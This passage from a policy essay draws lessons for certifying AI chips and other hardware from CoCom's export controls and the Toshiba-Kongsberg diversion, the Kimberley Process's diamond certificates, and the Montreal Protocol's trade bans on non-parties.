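CoCom could do little about such cases. It had a staff of about a dozen, a yearly budget of roughly $500,000 and no power to punish a member. National licensing offices, customs services and police forces handled all enforcement. As one safeguard, the importing country's government confirmed in a pair of documents that the goods would arrive and that nobody would re-export them without its approval.

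Members also had different stakes in the rules. Trade with the communist bloc made up 1.7 per cent of American exports, but between 2 and 6 per cent of the total trade of the larger European countries. The United States favoured stricter controls and kept its own longer list, on which only 124 of 214 categories matched CoCom's. Many European engineers and business people saw CoCom as a way to protect American industry, according to Wicken's 1988 study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*.

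### Bringing in the neutral states

Austria, Sweden and Switzerland were not members of CoCom. Wrubel names all three as important routes for diverting controlled goods, and as places where communist states could buy some listed products directly. Some neutral countries did between 10 and 25 per cent of their trade with the East, so they had more to lose from joining an embargo than the United States did.

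The United States got countries outside CoCom to cooperate mainly by controlling access to aid and goods they needed. The Battle Act of 1951 denied American aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the communist bloc. In the same year Switzerland agreed, in the Hotz-Linder Agreement, to restrict its own strategic exports, although it remained officially neutral. American re-export rules also required foreign companies to get permission from Washington before reselling certain American goods, and sometimes products with American parts. A Swedish company that wanted American components therefore had a reason to comply even though Sweden had not joined CoCom. A 1985 change to American export law rewarded non-members that adopted controls comparable to CoCom's by letting American exporters sell to them on the same licensing terms as to members.

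These arrangements brought neutral countries into the system in practice without making them join a Western alliance. A hardware regime could similarly offer certified chips on easy terms to any state that controlled their resale. Allies could resent these resale conditions, as some CoCom members resented American re-export rules that they saw as infringing their sovereignty.

### The propeller machines

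CoCom's best-known failure involved two members, Japan and Norway. In 1979 or 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, to find machines for milling ship propellers. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, which was about half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. The Soviet buyers wanted the machines' controllers, the computers that guide the cutting, to come from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state. C. Itoh, a large trading house, handled the export because Wako Koeki was already under scrutiny for its trade with Vietnam.

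The important feature was the number of axes, meaning the directions in which a machine can move or turn at the same time. More axes allow it to cut more complicated curves. CoCom allowed controllers for two axes, and the first order was for machines with nine. Each weighed at least 100 tonnes, was two storeys high and could shape a propeller up to 11 metres across. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives details of both orders:

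| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 1981 | April 1983 |
| Toshiba machines | Four, with nine axes | Four, with five axes |
| Price | $17.4 million | $10.7 million |
| False description | A less capable model for a civilian electricity project | Drilling machines |
| In use in Leningrad | Two installed by December 1983, the others later | All by late 1984 |

In May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry for a licence to export a two-axis model that did not appear in its sales brochures. Kongsberg, whose contract was worth about $2 million, told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers were also the permitted two-axis version. Both governments approved the exports. Wicken explains that customs services in member countries were not equipped to examine such machines, so officials relied on the companies' paperwork.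 The Japanese ministry had 34 inspectors for CoCom rules and Norway had six export-licensing officials, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488.

A physical inspection might not have caught the deception anyway. After the machines reached Leningrad, Kongsberg employees converted them back to the higher, illegal capability, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Certified hardware would be open to the same trick if a manufacturer's engineers could switch off the checker after a device had passed its tests at the border. Inspectors would need to check devices in use, or the design would have to prevent even the manufacturer from removing the restriction.

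### Disclosure and punishment

Hitori Kumagai, who had worked for Wako Koeki in Moscow, wrote to CoCom about the exports in December 1985. Pentagon officials, however, said they had discovered the exports by piecing together a series of clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a declassified article from the CIA's journal, describes what followed. The United States raised the matter with Japan in early or mid-1986 and again in December, but Japan rejected the allegations both times, relying the second time on information from Toshiba. In early 1987, Norway began a serious investigation, while Japan issued another denial. Japan admitted the violation only between May and July, after the American press had reported the story. By then the first machines had been in the Soviet Union for about four years.

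Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $16,000), less than a thousandth of the value of the first order, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. The Japanese government imposed a much heavier penalty by banning Toshiba Machine's exports to communist countries for a year, which King's College London reports cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. The chairman and president of its parent company also resigned.

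Many members of the US Congress wanted to punish the whole Toshiba group. Congressional aides quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* said that banning its products for two to five years could cost it $20 billion in sales. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions and wanted to work with allies to improve CoCom. The law Congress passed in August 1988 was much narrower than a general ban. It shut Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company out of the American market for three years, but restricted their parent companies only in sales to the US government. Punishing a close ally's largest companies would have been expensive for Americans too, which is the credibility problem Barrett describes in treaties.

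Both governments reformed their systems. Japan raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and planned to more than double its inspectors to 80. Norway proposed a 50 per cent increase in licensing staff and wanted to extend the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten. Nearly three years after the scandal, a paper published by the National Academies described Japan's controls as far more rigorous than ever before. The United States could encourage such changes but could not make them. A speaker at the Heritage Foundation said that only Japanese law could stop a company like Toshiba before a violation.

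Even a government with good intelligence may struggle to act against a partner. In August 1987 the CIA told American officials that it had "strong—but not conclusive" evidence of another diversion, of microelectronics technology from Toshiba Corporation itself to Eastern Europe. Japan denied any wrongdoing. *The Toshiba Case* describes pressure on the CIA to revise its assessment, and says a US defence official thought the agency should report only what it could prove in court. A hardware regime would face similar arguments whenever spies suspected a member but could not publish their evidence.

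### Other leaks through members

The propeller machines were part of a longer history of illegal sales. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 controllers to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Most controlled three axes, one more than the rules allowed, and Wicken thinks these hardly improved Soviet production technology. Three orders were more serious because they included controllers for five or nine axes.

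Kongsberg's controllers often went into machines made by other companies. The police report named suspected violators in France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, all CoCom members. Only West Germany responded to Norway's requests for help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The police also found that officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed important documents about the sales.

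Money partly explains the sale. Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy, and CoCom's rules kept it from selling its best products in a market where it had done well. But some Toshiba employees justified the sale by saying that companies in other countries broke the rules too. If people think that way, undetected cheating by one member can spread to others, so a hardware regime would benefit from publishing enough inspection results to show that most members comply.

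### How much the machines quietened Soviet submarines

American critics claimed that the damage was very large. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO specialists could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them from only 10. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to make up for it. That is up to a thousand times what the Soviet Union paid for the machines and controllers. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so none of the estimates is very reliable.

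The Soviet navy could also learn about submarine noise from spies. John Walker, an American naval officer, ran a ring that passed secrets to Moscow for 17 years. The US navy secretary, John Lehman, said the ring was "in no small measure" responsible for Soviet progress in quietening submarines, while the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, blamed the milling machines. Both could be partly right, since in Wrubel's account the spies told the Soviet Union that propeller noise was giving its submarines away, and it then looked for machines to fix the problem.

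A third explanation is steady Soviet engineering. Norwegian defence researchers claimed that Soviet submarine noise had been halving every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, the twentyfold reduction that some politicians attributed to the machines would take about 13 years without any imported breakthrough. Some of the quieter classes also appeared too early for the machines to explain them. The Oscar class dates from 1981 and the Typhoon class from 1983, but only two machines had been installed by the end of 1983. Better engines, hull shapes and coatings probably contributed, and Wicken argues that engine noise mattered more than propeller noise for detection. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment of this kind, though Toshiba had an obvious interest in saying so.

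The machines' most plausible effect was to speed up production of quiet propellers. Experts in Norway and the United States seem to have agreed that Soviet workers could finish such propellers by hand, as American workers still often did. But handwork was slow, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines. With the new machines, it could replace its noisy propellers much sooner. A few diverted machines can have a large effect when they make other equipment, because each one adds to output year after year.

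The public estimates also came from people with other aims. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many US Defense Department officials used CIA information about the case to argue for more submarine spending. Wicken describes how the Pentagon's technology security office publicised the affair while fighting to keep strict export controls. Supporters of a hardware mandate would have a similar reason to exaggerate the harm from each uncertified device, and companies selling them would have a reason to play it down.

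### The wider Soviet effort

The Soviet Union had a large organisation for acquiring Western technology. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how a state committee for science oversaw spending on legal purchases and turned to the intelligence services for what it could not get openly. Soviet agents also set up an American company that sent the Soviet Union $10 million worth of equipment for making microprocessors, according to a Senate study described in *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*.

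A CIA-directed study in 1985 found that Western equipment and documents had helped more than 5,000 Soviet military projects a year in the early 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985) reported that the Soviet Union had budgeted $1.4 billion a year during the previous decade for rare Western equipment and documents. The number of projects does not measure how much each one gained, since a single useful manual would have counted as help. The budget is better evidence of how much the Soviet leadership wanted the technology, and perhaps of how much the controls raised its price.

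### Smuggled computers and the Soviet lag

Soviet engineers copied much of their computer technology from the West. They took apart an IBM 360/40, a large office computer, and smuggled it through Poland in suitcases. They later copied a model from IBM's next series, the 370. IBM had announced the 360 series in 1964, but Soviet engineers were still working on their copies in 1972. At one point Soviet-bloc factories made only about 180 such machines a year.

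Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* reported that buyers often used false companies in Western Europe. Today's chip smugglers use shell companies in Asia in much the same way. In 1983 authorities in Sweden and West Germany seized parts of a VAX-11/782, a powerful American computer that smugglers had routed through South Africa. Press reports valued it at between $1.1 million and $2 million. A later attempt to smuggle a newer VAX also failed. The 1983 route shows that leakage involved a CoCom member, West Germany, as well as two non-members, South Africa and Sweden.

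Smuggled machines were also less useful than legally purchased ones, because their users could not call the manufacturer for help and the documentation was often unreliable. Copying a computer took time, and by the time the copy was in production, the original's designer had usually moved on to a newer one. Controls may have delayed Soviet computing even when they failed to keep a particular machine out.

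The evidence is consistent with the controls causing part of the delay in Soviet computing, but how much is uncertain. The CIA assessment *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up* lists several causes inside the Soviet system. Ministries quarrelled, computer users received poor support, and officials feared that computers could weaken the state's control over information. These problems would have held back Soviet computing even under free trade. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, argues that export controls played a critical role in the West's victory, but nobody can observe how the same Soviet economy would have developed without the embargo.

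Such a delay would help a hardware mandate more with AI chips than with DNA synthesisers, because a single smuggled synthesiser might be enough. Wrubel describes an American defence advisory report that recommended focusing controls on manufacturing knowledge and on "keystone" equipment, the machines essential to making other products. By that reasoning, a hardware regime should guard chip-making machines even more closely than chips, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would.

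### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it closed in 1994. Its members kept many of their controls until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. The arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods but targets no particular country. Members agree on common lists and exchange information about some of their exports, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and cannot veto another's sale.

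The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members include Russia as well as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, which CoCom never admitted, but not China. Additions to the control lists still require consensus, so Russia can block controls on technology it wants. This has become a serious problem since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom and several other members introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making technology without waiting for the arrangement's approval.

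Wide membership left fewer countries outside the rules but made the rules harder to update. A certified-hardware regime that required unanimity would have the same problem each time engineers found a flaw in an approved checker, because a member exploiting the flaw could block the fix.

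## The Kimberley Process: how uncertified diamonds acquire certificates

CoCom's members decided case by case what to sell to outsiders, but the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough (uncut) diamonds in force since 1 January 2003, forbids its members to trade rough diamonds with outsiders at all. An uncertified diamond is therefore worth much more to a dealer who can get a certificate for it. The scheme's main problem has been origin laundering, the use of official papers to conceal where a stone came from.

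Rebel groups paid for wars in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) partly by selling diamonds. In 1998 the UN Security Council told states to refuse Angolan diamonds that lacked a certificate from the Angolan government. Smugglers took the stones to neighbouring countries and exported them from there. Import records in the 1990s listed Liberia as the origin of diamonds worth billions of dollars, according to the Kimberley Process's *Third Year Review* (2006). Governments, diamond companies and campaigners then spent 30 months negotiating a system for the whole trade.

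Under the rules, which appear in EU law as *Annex I Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), each participant must issue a certificate for every shipment of rough diamonds it exports, accept only certified imports, and prevent trade with non-participants. It must also keep conflict diamonds out of its exports and share its production and trade figures. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict against legitimate governments. Decisions require consensus, and a review mission can enter a country only with its government's consent. No country has to join, and IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberly Process* (2013) describes membership as a political commitment.

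The Kimberley Process has 60 participants representing 86 countries and over 99 per cent of the rough diamond trade, according to its *Information for Business*. The trade's concentration probably helped the scheme attract members. When talks began in 2000, De Beers controlled more than 80 per cent of rough production, and most rough stones passed through Antwerp. The United States bought two-thirds of the world's diamonds, according to *Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, Associated Press, 2004). Once the scheme covered these buyers and sellers, a producer that stayed out had few customers left. Companies also feared that campaigners would put shoppers off diamonds, a pressure that makers of AI chips or factory robots might not face.

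### From the mine to the certificate

Partnership Africa Canada and Global Witness's *The Key to Kimberley*, a study of seven countries in 2004, describes how diamonds were traded in Ghana. In the mining town of Akwatia, people could buy and sell diamonds without paperwork at an informal market on Thursdays and Sundays. Licensed buyers took stones to the capital, Accra, and recorded each sale to an exporter on a voucher with the seller's name and registration number, the weight and the price. A state company valued the diamonds, paid the sellers through a bank and issued the export certificate.

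| Stage | Evidence of origin | Whose word it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Digger sells a stone | Often none | The digger |
| Licensed buyer sells to an exporter | Voucher | The buyer |
| Government approves the export | Vouchers and a valuation | The national authority |
| Another country imports the parcel | Certificate and unbroken seal | The exporting country's authority |
| A trading centre re-exports it | Earlier certificates and company records | The trading centre's authority and dealers |

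The controls after the voucher were fairly good, but the study found that "the trail runs cold one or two transactions upstream". A smuggled stone that entered the supply chain before the voucher stage could leave Ghana with a genuine certificate. Large industrial mines are easier to supervise. In Angola they sent their whole output directly to the state seller, so stones from elsewhere would stand out. But Angola also had an estimated 270,000 to 400,000 illicit miners over 12 years, and the only evidence of origin for stones from small-scale digging was the purchase records of buying offices.

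Later trade can also obscure where diamonds were mined. Dealers sort stones from many countries into new parcels by size and quality. If a parcel's origins are mixed or unknown, the scheme's guidelines recommend a row of asterisks in the space for the country of mining. The new certificate still declares the parcel conflict-free, but an importer has to trust that somebody checked every stone earlier.

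### Comparing production and trade figures

A country cannot export more diamonds than it has mined, imported and held in stock. If its stocks are small, the unexplained amount is:

unexplained exports = exports − production − imports

The Republic of Congo, a smaller neighbour of the DRC, failed this test. It exported about 5.2 million carats a year (a carat is 0.2 grams) and reported no imports. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* put its production at about 50,000 carats, which leaves 5.15 million carats, or 99 per cent of exports, unexplained. A review mission visited in May and June 2004 and concluded that nearly all the stones had been smuggled in. The scheme removed the country on 9 July.

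The Sun Journal reported that the Congolese government insisted all the diamonds came from the country's own mines. That claim shows the main weakness of the test, which is that a government that launders diamonds can add them to its production figure, reducing the unexplained amount to zero. The reviewers therefore needed an independent estimate of what the country's mines could produce, as well as permission to enter, which the government gave.

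The Republic of Congo should probably never have qualified for the Kimberley Process. Global Witness, a British campaign group that investigates the diamond trade, explains in *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth* (2004) that the scheme had admitted the country for passing suitable regulations, without checking whether officials enforced them. Participants did not agree on voluntary review visits until October 2003. A hardware regime that admitted states because of their laws alone would risk admitting states that do not enforce them.

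Removal from the Kimberley Process shut the Republic of Congo out of the main diamond markets. The scheme's 2006 review says the removal contributed to the rise in the DRC's official diamond exports, from $395 million in 2002 to $771 million in 2004, because smugglers had lost a route. The DRC's war had also just ended, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the removal. Some of the trade moved elsewhere. Lebanon, which the scheme had suspended in 2004, imported rough diamonds worth $156 million from the Republic of Congo, according to Lebanese customs data that Global Witness (2005) obtained. The rules allowed this, since non-participants may trade with each other. The scheme later readmitted the Republic of Congo after the country convinced experts that it had tightened its controls, according to Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP*.

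Investigators can also compare one country's import records with another's export records. If one country records imports from another that recorded no matching exports, one set of figures is wrong. Global Witness's *Loopholes in the Kimberley Process* used UN trade data to find $10.2 million in possible illegal trade between participants and non-participants.

The average price per carat is another clue to smuggling. Ghana's 927,000 carats in 2003 were worth $21.75 million, or about $23 a carat. If smugglers had added 100,000 carats worth $200 each, the average would have jumped to about $41. But stones from neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire were similar to Ghana's in quality and value, so adding them would hardly have changed the average. Declared values can also be false. Investigators found that Congolese officials had declared gem-quality stones in Switzerland at an average of 98 cents a carat,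 when the average market price was $75.90.

World totals are harder to interpret. India imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026), while Asianet Newsable's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026) puts world production at under 99 million. This gap could arise without laundering, because dealers may have sold old stock and a stone imported twice is counted twice.

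### Côte d'Ivoire, Zimbabwe and the Central African Republic

In Côte d'Ivoire, rebels held two of the main mining areas, which produced an estimated 200,000 carats a year. The government banned exports in November 2002, so no Ivorian stone could legally enter the scheme. A UN panel of experts and Global Witness nevertheless found smuggling routes out of the north and the south. Some ran through countries outside the scheme, and others may have led to participating countries, where the stones were given false papers. If all 200,000 carats had gone through Ghana, they would have raised its export volume by about a fifth.

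The Security Council banned Ivorian diamond exports in December 2005. Ghana, Guinea, Sierra Leone and Togo agreed to record the characteristics of their own stones so that experts could recognise foreign ones. By October 2006, one participant had reported confiscating one suspected Ivorian shipment. Participants did catch other kinds of illegal parcels. The three that reported the most cases (the European Community, Sierra Leone and Australia) had together seized roughly 13,000 carats since 2003.

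Soldiers took control of Zimbabwe's Marange diamond fields in late 2008, and human rights groups reported that the soldiers had killed about 200 informal miners. The Kimberley Process halted exports from Marange in 2009 over smuggling and poor controls, then let them resume in November 2011. The violence did not make these stones conflict diamonds, because the scheme uses that term only for diamonds that fund rebels, and the soldiers worked for the government.

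The scheme suspended the Central African Republic in 2013 after rebels seized power there. It lifted the last restrictions on 15 November 2024, so no diamonds anywhere were still officially labelled "conflict", according to the trade magazine JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. Rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas, according to an International Crisis Group report from the previous month that JCK cites.

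### The claim that 99.8 per cent of diamonds are conflict-free

Supporters often say the scheme keeps the trade 99.8 per cent free of conflict diamonds. The Indian Express's *What are 'blood diamonds' and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026) repeated the figure. It probably comes from an estimate in the 2006 review, which added Côte d'Ivoire's 200,000 carats a year to roughly 140,000 from Liberia, then also under UN sanctions. The total was 0.2 per cent of the 160 million carats that participants reported mining in 2004.

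The reviewers advised great caution. The Liberian figure was based on a UN panel's estimate that production was worth $1.2 million a month and an assumed price of $100 a carat. The total left out diamonds from the continuing fighting in the eastern DRC and the far larger volume of ordinary smuggling. In Sierra Leone, one of the success stories, reviewers thought that official channels captured at most 80 per cent of production. A twenty-year-old estimate of two countries' output is weak evidence of how well certificates work today.

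Conflict diamonds became much rarer. Estimates of their share of world production from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s range from 4 to 15 per cent. But Angola's war ended in 2002, before the scheme began, and peace alone would have reduced the share. According to the review, the price of illicit stones fell relative to legal ones because reputable traders would no longer buy them, which is better evidence that certification had some effect. Those running a hardware regime could watch for a similar discount on uncertified devices.

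Global Witness, whose 1998 report on Angola helped start the negotiations, left the scheme in December 2011. It objected that the scheme had let Marange exports resume and had failed to deal with smuggling from Côte d'Ivoire or with Venezuela's breaches of the rules. It also thought shoppers still could not be sure where their diamonds came from. The official figure for the share of conflict diamonds doesn't address these objections, because it includes only diamonds that meet the scheme's definition and can fall to zero even while soldiers are killing miners.

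### Russian diamonds and the consensus rule

Russia, a major diamond producer and a participant in the scheme, has used the consensus rule to keep its invasion of Ukraine off the agenda, according to the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024). The EU and other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, therefore imposed their own bans on Russian diamonds. To enforce the bans, they need to know where each stone came from, which a certificate for a mixed parcel may not show. The EU also wanted to trace polished stones, which the Kimberley rules do not cover. Similarly, a hardware mandate that covered only chips sold separately would not cover an uncertified chip inside a drone.

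*EU Adds Key Exemptions to Russian Diamond Sanctions* (Freedman, 2024) reports that in June 2024 the EU postponed the mandatory start of the tracing system from September 2024 to March 2025 and made concessions for stones that predated the sanctions. If a hardware mandate made similar concessions for older devices, smugglers could try to pass off new ones as old.

Attempts to widen the definition of conflict diamonds have repeatedly failed. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* describes five days of talks in Dubai in November 2025, where Western countries wanted the definition to cover violence by state forces, but many African producers saw this as a threat to their sovereignty. Delegates met again in New Delhi on 30 November 2026. The president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, asked them to settle the matter that week to avoid another three-year review.

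### The World Trade Organization waiver

The ban on trade with non-participants conflicts with a basic World Trade Organization (WTO) rule. As JCK explained in 2003, a member must offer all its trading partners the same conditions and cannot refuse goods from one that it accepts from another. Canada and ten other countries asked for a waiver, a temporary exemption from WTO obligations. The first ran until December 2006. Members have renewed it since, and a request for another extension was on the agenda in December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024).

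A hardware regime that banned uncertified devices wherever they came from might not need a WTO waiver, since it would apply the same standard to every country. It would have more difficulty if it refused all devices from non-participants, even safe ones, as the diamond scheme does and as the ozone treaty does for certain chemicals. WTO rules require three-quarters of members to approve a waiver, and in practice they seek consensus. Few countries had much to lose from the diamond ban, but many more would lose from a ban on their chips or drones, and those that rejected the regime could vote against the waiver.

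### Cryptographic identities for devices

Paper certificates can be forged, and the Kimberley Process has warned traders about fake DRC certificates. The United Arab Emirates presented its first live digital certificate at the New Delhi meeting. The newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports that officials can scan a code to confirm that the certificate is genuine and see who issued it and when. Paper certificates remain compulsory, and an international trial of digital ones is due in 2027. But a digital certificate would not have stopped the Republic of Congo, whose genuine certificates contained false information. A digital certificate also identifies a parcel rather than the stones inside, so a dealer could still swap the stones.

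A device can prove its identity. The factory puts a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and signs a statement that the matching public key belongs to an approved device. An inspector later sends the device a random number. The device signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the reply against the public key and the factory's statement. Another device can't pass the check with a copy of the statement unless it also has the private key, and an old reply won't pass because the random number changes each time.

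This makes it hard to pass off an ordinary uncertified device as a certified one, but the inspector still has to trust the factory. A dishonest manufacturer could put valid keys in devices whose checkers do not work, just as Congolese officials issued valid certificates for smuggled stones. A thief who extracted a key from one device could use it in another. It would be worst if someone stole the factory's signing key, because the thief could then approve any number of devices, and inspectors would have to stop trusting every device that depended on that key.

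Inspectors could compare the number of keys issued with the number of chips a factory can make, much as reviewers compared Congo's diamond exports with what its mines could produce. This should be easier for advanced AI chips, which come from a few factories, than for diamonds, which come from hundreds of thousands of diggers. The comparison would not reveal devices with defective checkers, because each would still have one key, so inspectors would also have to take samples apart. Small drones are more like diamonds, because many workshops can assemble them and inspectors could not visit every workshop.

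## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, bars its members from trading certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, much as the Kimberley Process does with rough diamonds. By 2009 every country had joined. No other treaty in this field has been as successful at bringing in holdouts, but experts disagree about how much the trade ban contributed.

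Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could rise that high and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam and to clean electronic parts. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so a country outside the Montreal Protocol could undo its members' cuts. The original treaty required members to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their production and consumption of halons, which are used to fight fires. Developed countries later agreed to end nearly all use of halons by the end of 1993 and of CFCs by the end of 1995.

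### The entry-into-force clause

Under Article 16 of the treaty, published on the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) website, the protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after that condition was met.

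The Protocol's minimum-participation clause is based mainly on market share. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives 1986 consumption for 19 countries and the European Community, which totalled about 1.15 million tonnes. The United States used 32 per cent of this and the European Community 30 per cent. If either had stayed out, nearly all the other consumers would have had to ratify for the treaty to start. So no government risked giving up CFCs while the largest users carried on. China used only 4 per cent and India 0.2 per cent, so the treaty could start without them.

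### Article 4

Article 4 deals first with trade in the chemicals themselves. Members had to stop importing them from non-members within a year of the treaty's start, which meant by January 1990. In the original text, UNEP's *Article 4*, only developing countries had to stop exporting to non-members, from 1993, but amendments extended this ban to all members. The way the treaty measures consumption put further pressure on exporters:

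consumption = production + imports − exports

A member that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 was counted as consuming 80. From 1993, however, members could no longer deduct exports to non-members. If the 20 tonnes went to a non-member, the exporter was counted as consuming 100, which gave it a reason to persuade its customers to join.

The next ban covered products containing the chemicals. Members listed six groups of products, including vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration equipment, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. The list took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected had a year to ban imports of these products from non-members. Members never drew up lists for the chemicals they added to the treaty later. Those chemicals were due to be phased out before the product bans could start, and the main producers had already joined.

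Article 4 also covered products made with CFCs but not containing them, from electronics to frozen food. It gave members five years to decide whether banning their import from non-members was feasible. In 1993 an expert panel reported that detecting traces of the chemicals would be very expensive for some products and impossible for others, such as electronics that manufacturers had cleaned with CFCs. The panel concluded that the cost of detection would greatly outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer. Members accepted this advice in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, which calls a ban "not feasible" at that stage, and they never introduced one.

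A hardware treaty would meet the same difficulty with goods designed on uncertified chips, unless it certified whole states, as jurisdictional certification would.

A non-member could avoid the bans without joining if it had submitted data showing that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and the members found that it did. Governments had not yet agreed on this exemption in the negotiating draft published by UNEP, where it still appears in brackets. The exemption means that the bans penalise countries for failing to control the chemicals rather than for refusing to sign. The OECD lists it among the points that might help to justify the bans under World Trade Organization rules, and knew of no trade dispute that had arisen from them. A hardware treaty could exempt Taiwan on the same terms.

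The treaty is also easier to update than CoCom's lists or the Kimberley rules. Members can bring forward the deadline for a listed chemical by majority vote, although in practice they seek consensus, and the change binds all of them six months later. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under the amended UNEP text, a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical. A hardware treaty could use the majority-vote procedure to withdraw approval from a faulty checker.

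### Delays and payments for developing countries

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person each year had ten extra years to meet each limit. Developed members could exceed their production limits by up to 15 per cent to supply these countries, so that they would not need to build their own factories.

Even with the delay and the trade bans, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined. These countries had done little to cause the problem, and millions of their people would soon be able to afford a refrigerator. China and India, with nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, made clear that they would join only if they received enough financial help.

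In June 1990, members meeting in London agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. It pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. Rich members contribute according to the United Nations' scale of assessments, and a committee with equal numbers from rich and developing countries approves the projects. The first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to cover China and India. China joined the treaty in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

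Developing countries that joined the protocol did not have to freeze their use of CFCs until 1999. It was therefore legal for China's consumption to rise from 46,600 tonnes in 1986 to 90,900 in 1994, and for India's to nearly triple from a much lower level.

The payments were small for a global problem. Members agreed on $1.29 billion for 1991 to 1999, or about $143 million a year, a tiny fraction of the side payments in the climate-club simulation described earlier. In 1997 the World Bank expected projects worth $250 million to eliminate just over 50,000 tonnes of yearly use, at about $5,000 a tonne. But the Fund was slow to pay at first, and it gave some countries a reason to acquire CFC factories quickly so they could claim more compensation. A fund that paid countries to close uncertified chip factories might give them the same reason to acquire more.

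### What brought every country in

Barrett considers the trade restrictions the main incentive to join. In a 1996 study of the restrictions, Duncan Brack also concluded that they had helped significantly to attract members. South Korea is the best example. Its CFC production rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient in CFCs. It also expected switching to cost much more than any payment from the Fund would cover. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and staying outside the treaty threatened their access to American and European markets. South Korea joined in 1992.

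That threat came largely from the proposed ban on products made with CFCs, and members abandoned the proposal a year later. South Korea may therefore have responded partly to a threat that nobody could have carried out. It had other reasons to join, including access to new technology and clear signals from multinational companies that CFCs would be phased out.

*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) describes the sanctions as so credible that members never had to use them, though the import ban had been in force against every country still outside since January 1990. Members never had to cut off a major holdout's supplies, because China, India and South Korea had joined by the time the general ban on exports of CFCs to non-members began in January 1993. By 1997 only 24 countries remained outside, with about 120 million people between them and no significant production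 or consumption.

The trade bans put less pressure on countries with large domestic markets, which could make their own CFCs and sell the products made with them at home. The OECD considers the payments crucial for these countries. The bans had applied to China and India since 1990, but both waited for the Fund before joining.

Another explanation is that CFCs were becoming easy to give up. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes American support for the ozone treaty and rejection of the Kyoto climate treaty to differences in perceived costs and benefits. DuPont, a major American CFC producer, announced in October 1986 that substitutes could be on sale in large quantities within five years, given suitable incentives. Barrett accepts that conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss threatened every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing CFCs was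 fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market for the one they lost.

But cheap substitutes were partly a result of the treaty. American industries had argued that no affordable alternatives existed, and the prospect of a phase-out gave companies a reason to develop some. The chemical companies also kept less of the market than they had hoped. In 1989 DuPont expected methods without any fluorocarbons, such as cleaning circuit boards with water, to replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000, and by 1993 it had raised that forecast to 49 per cent.

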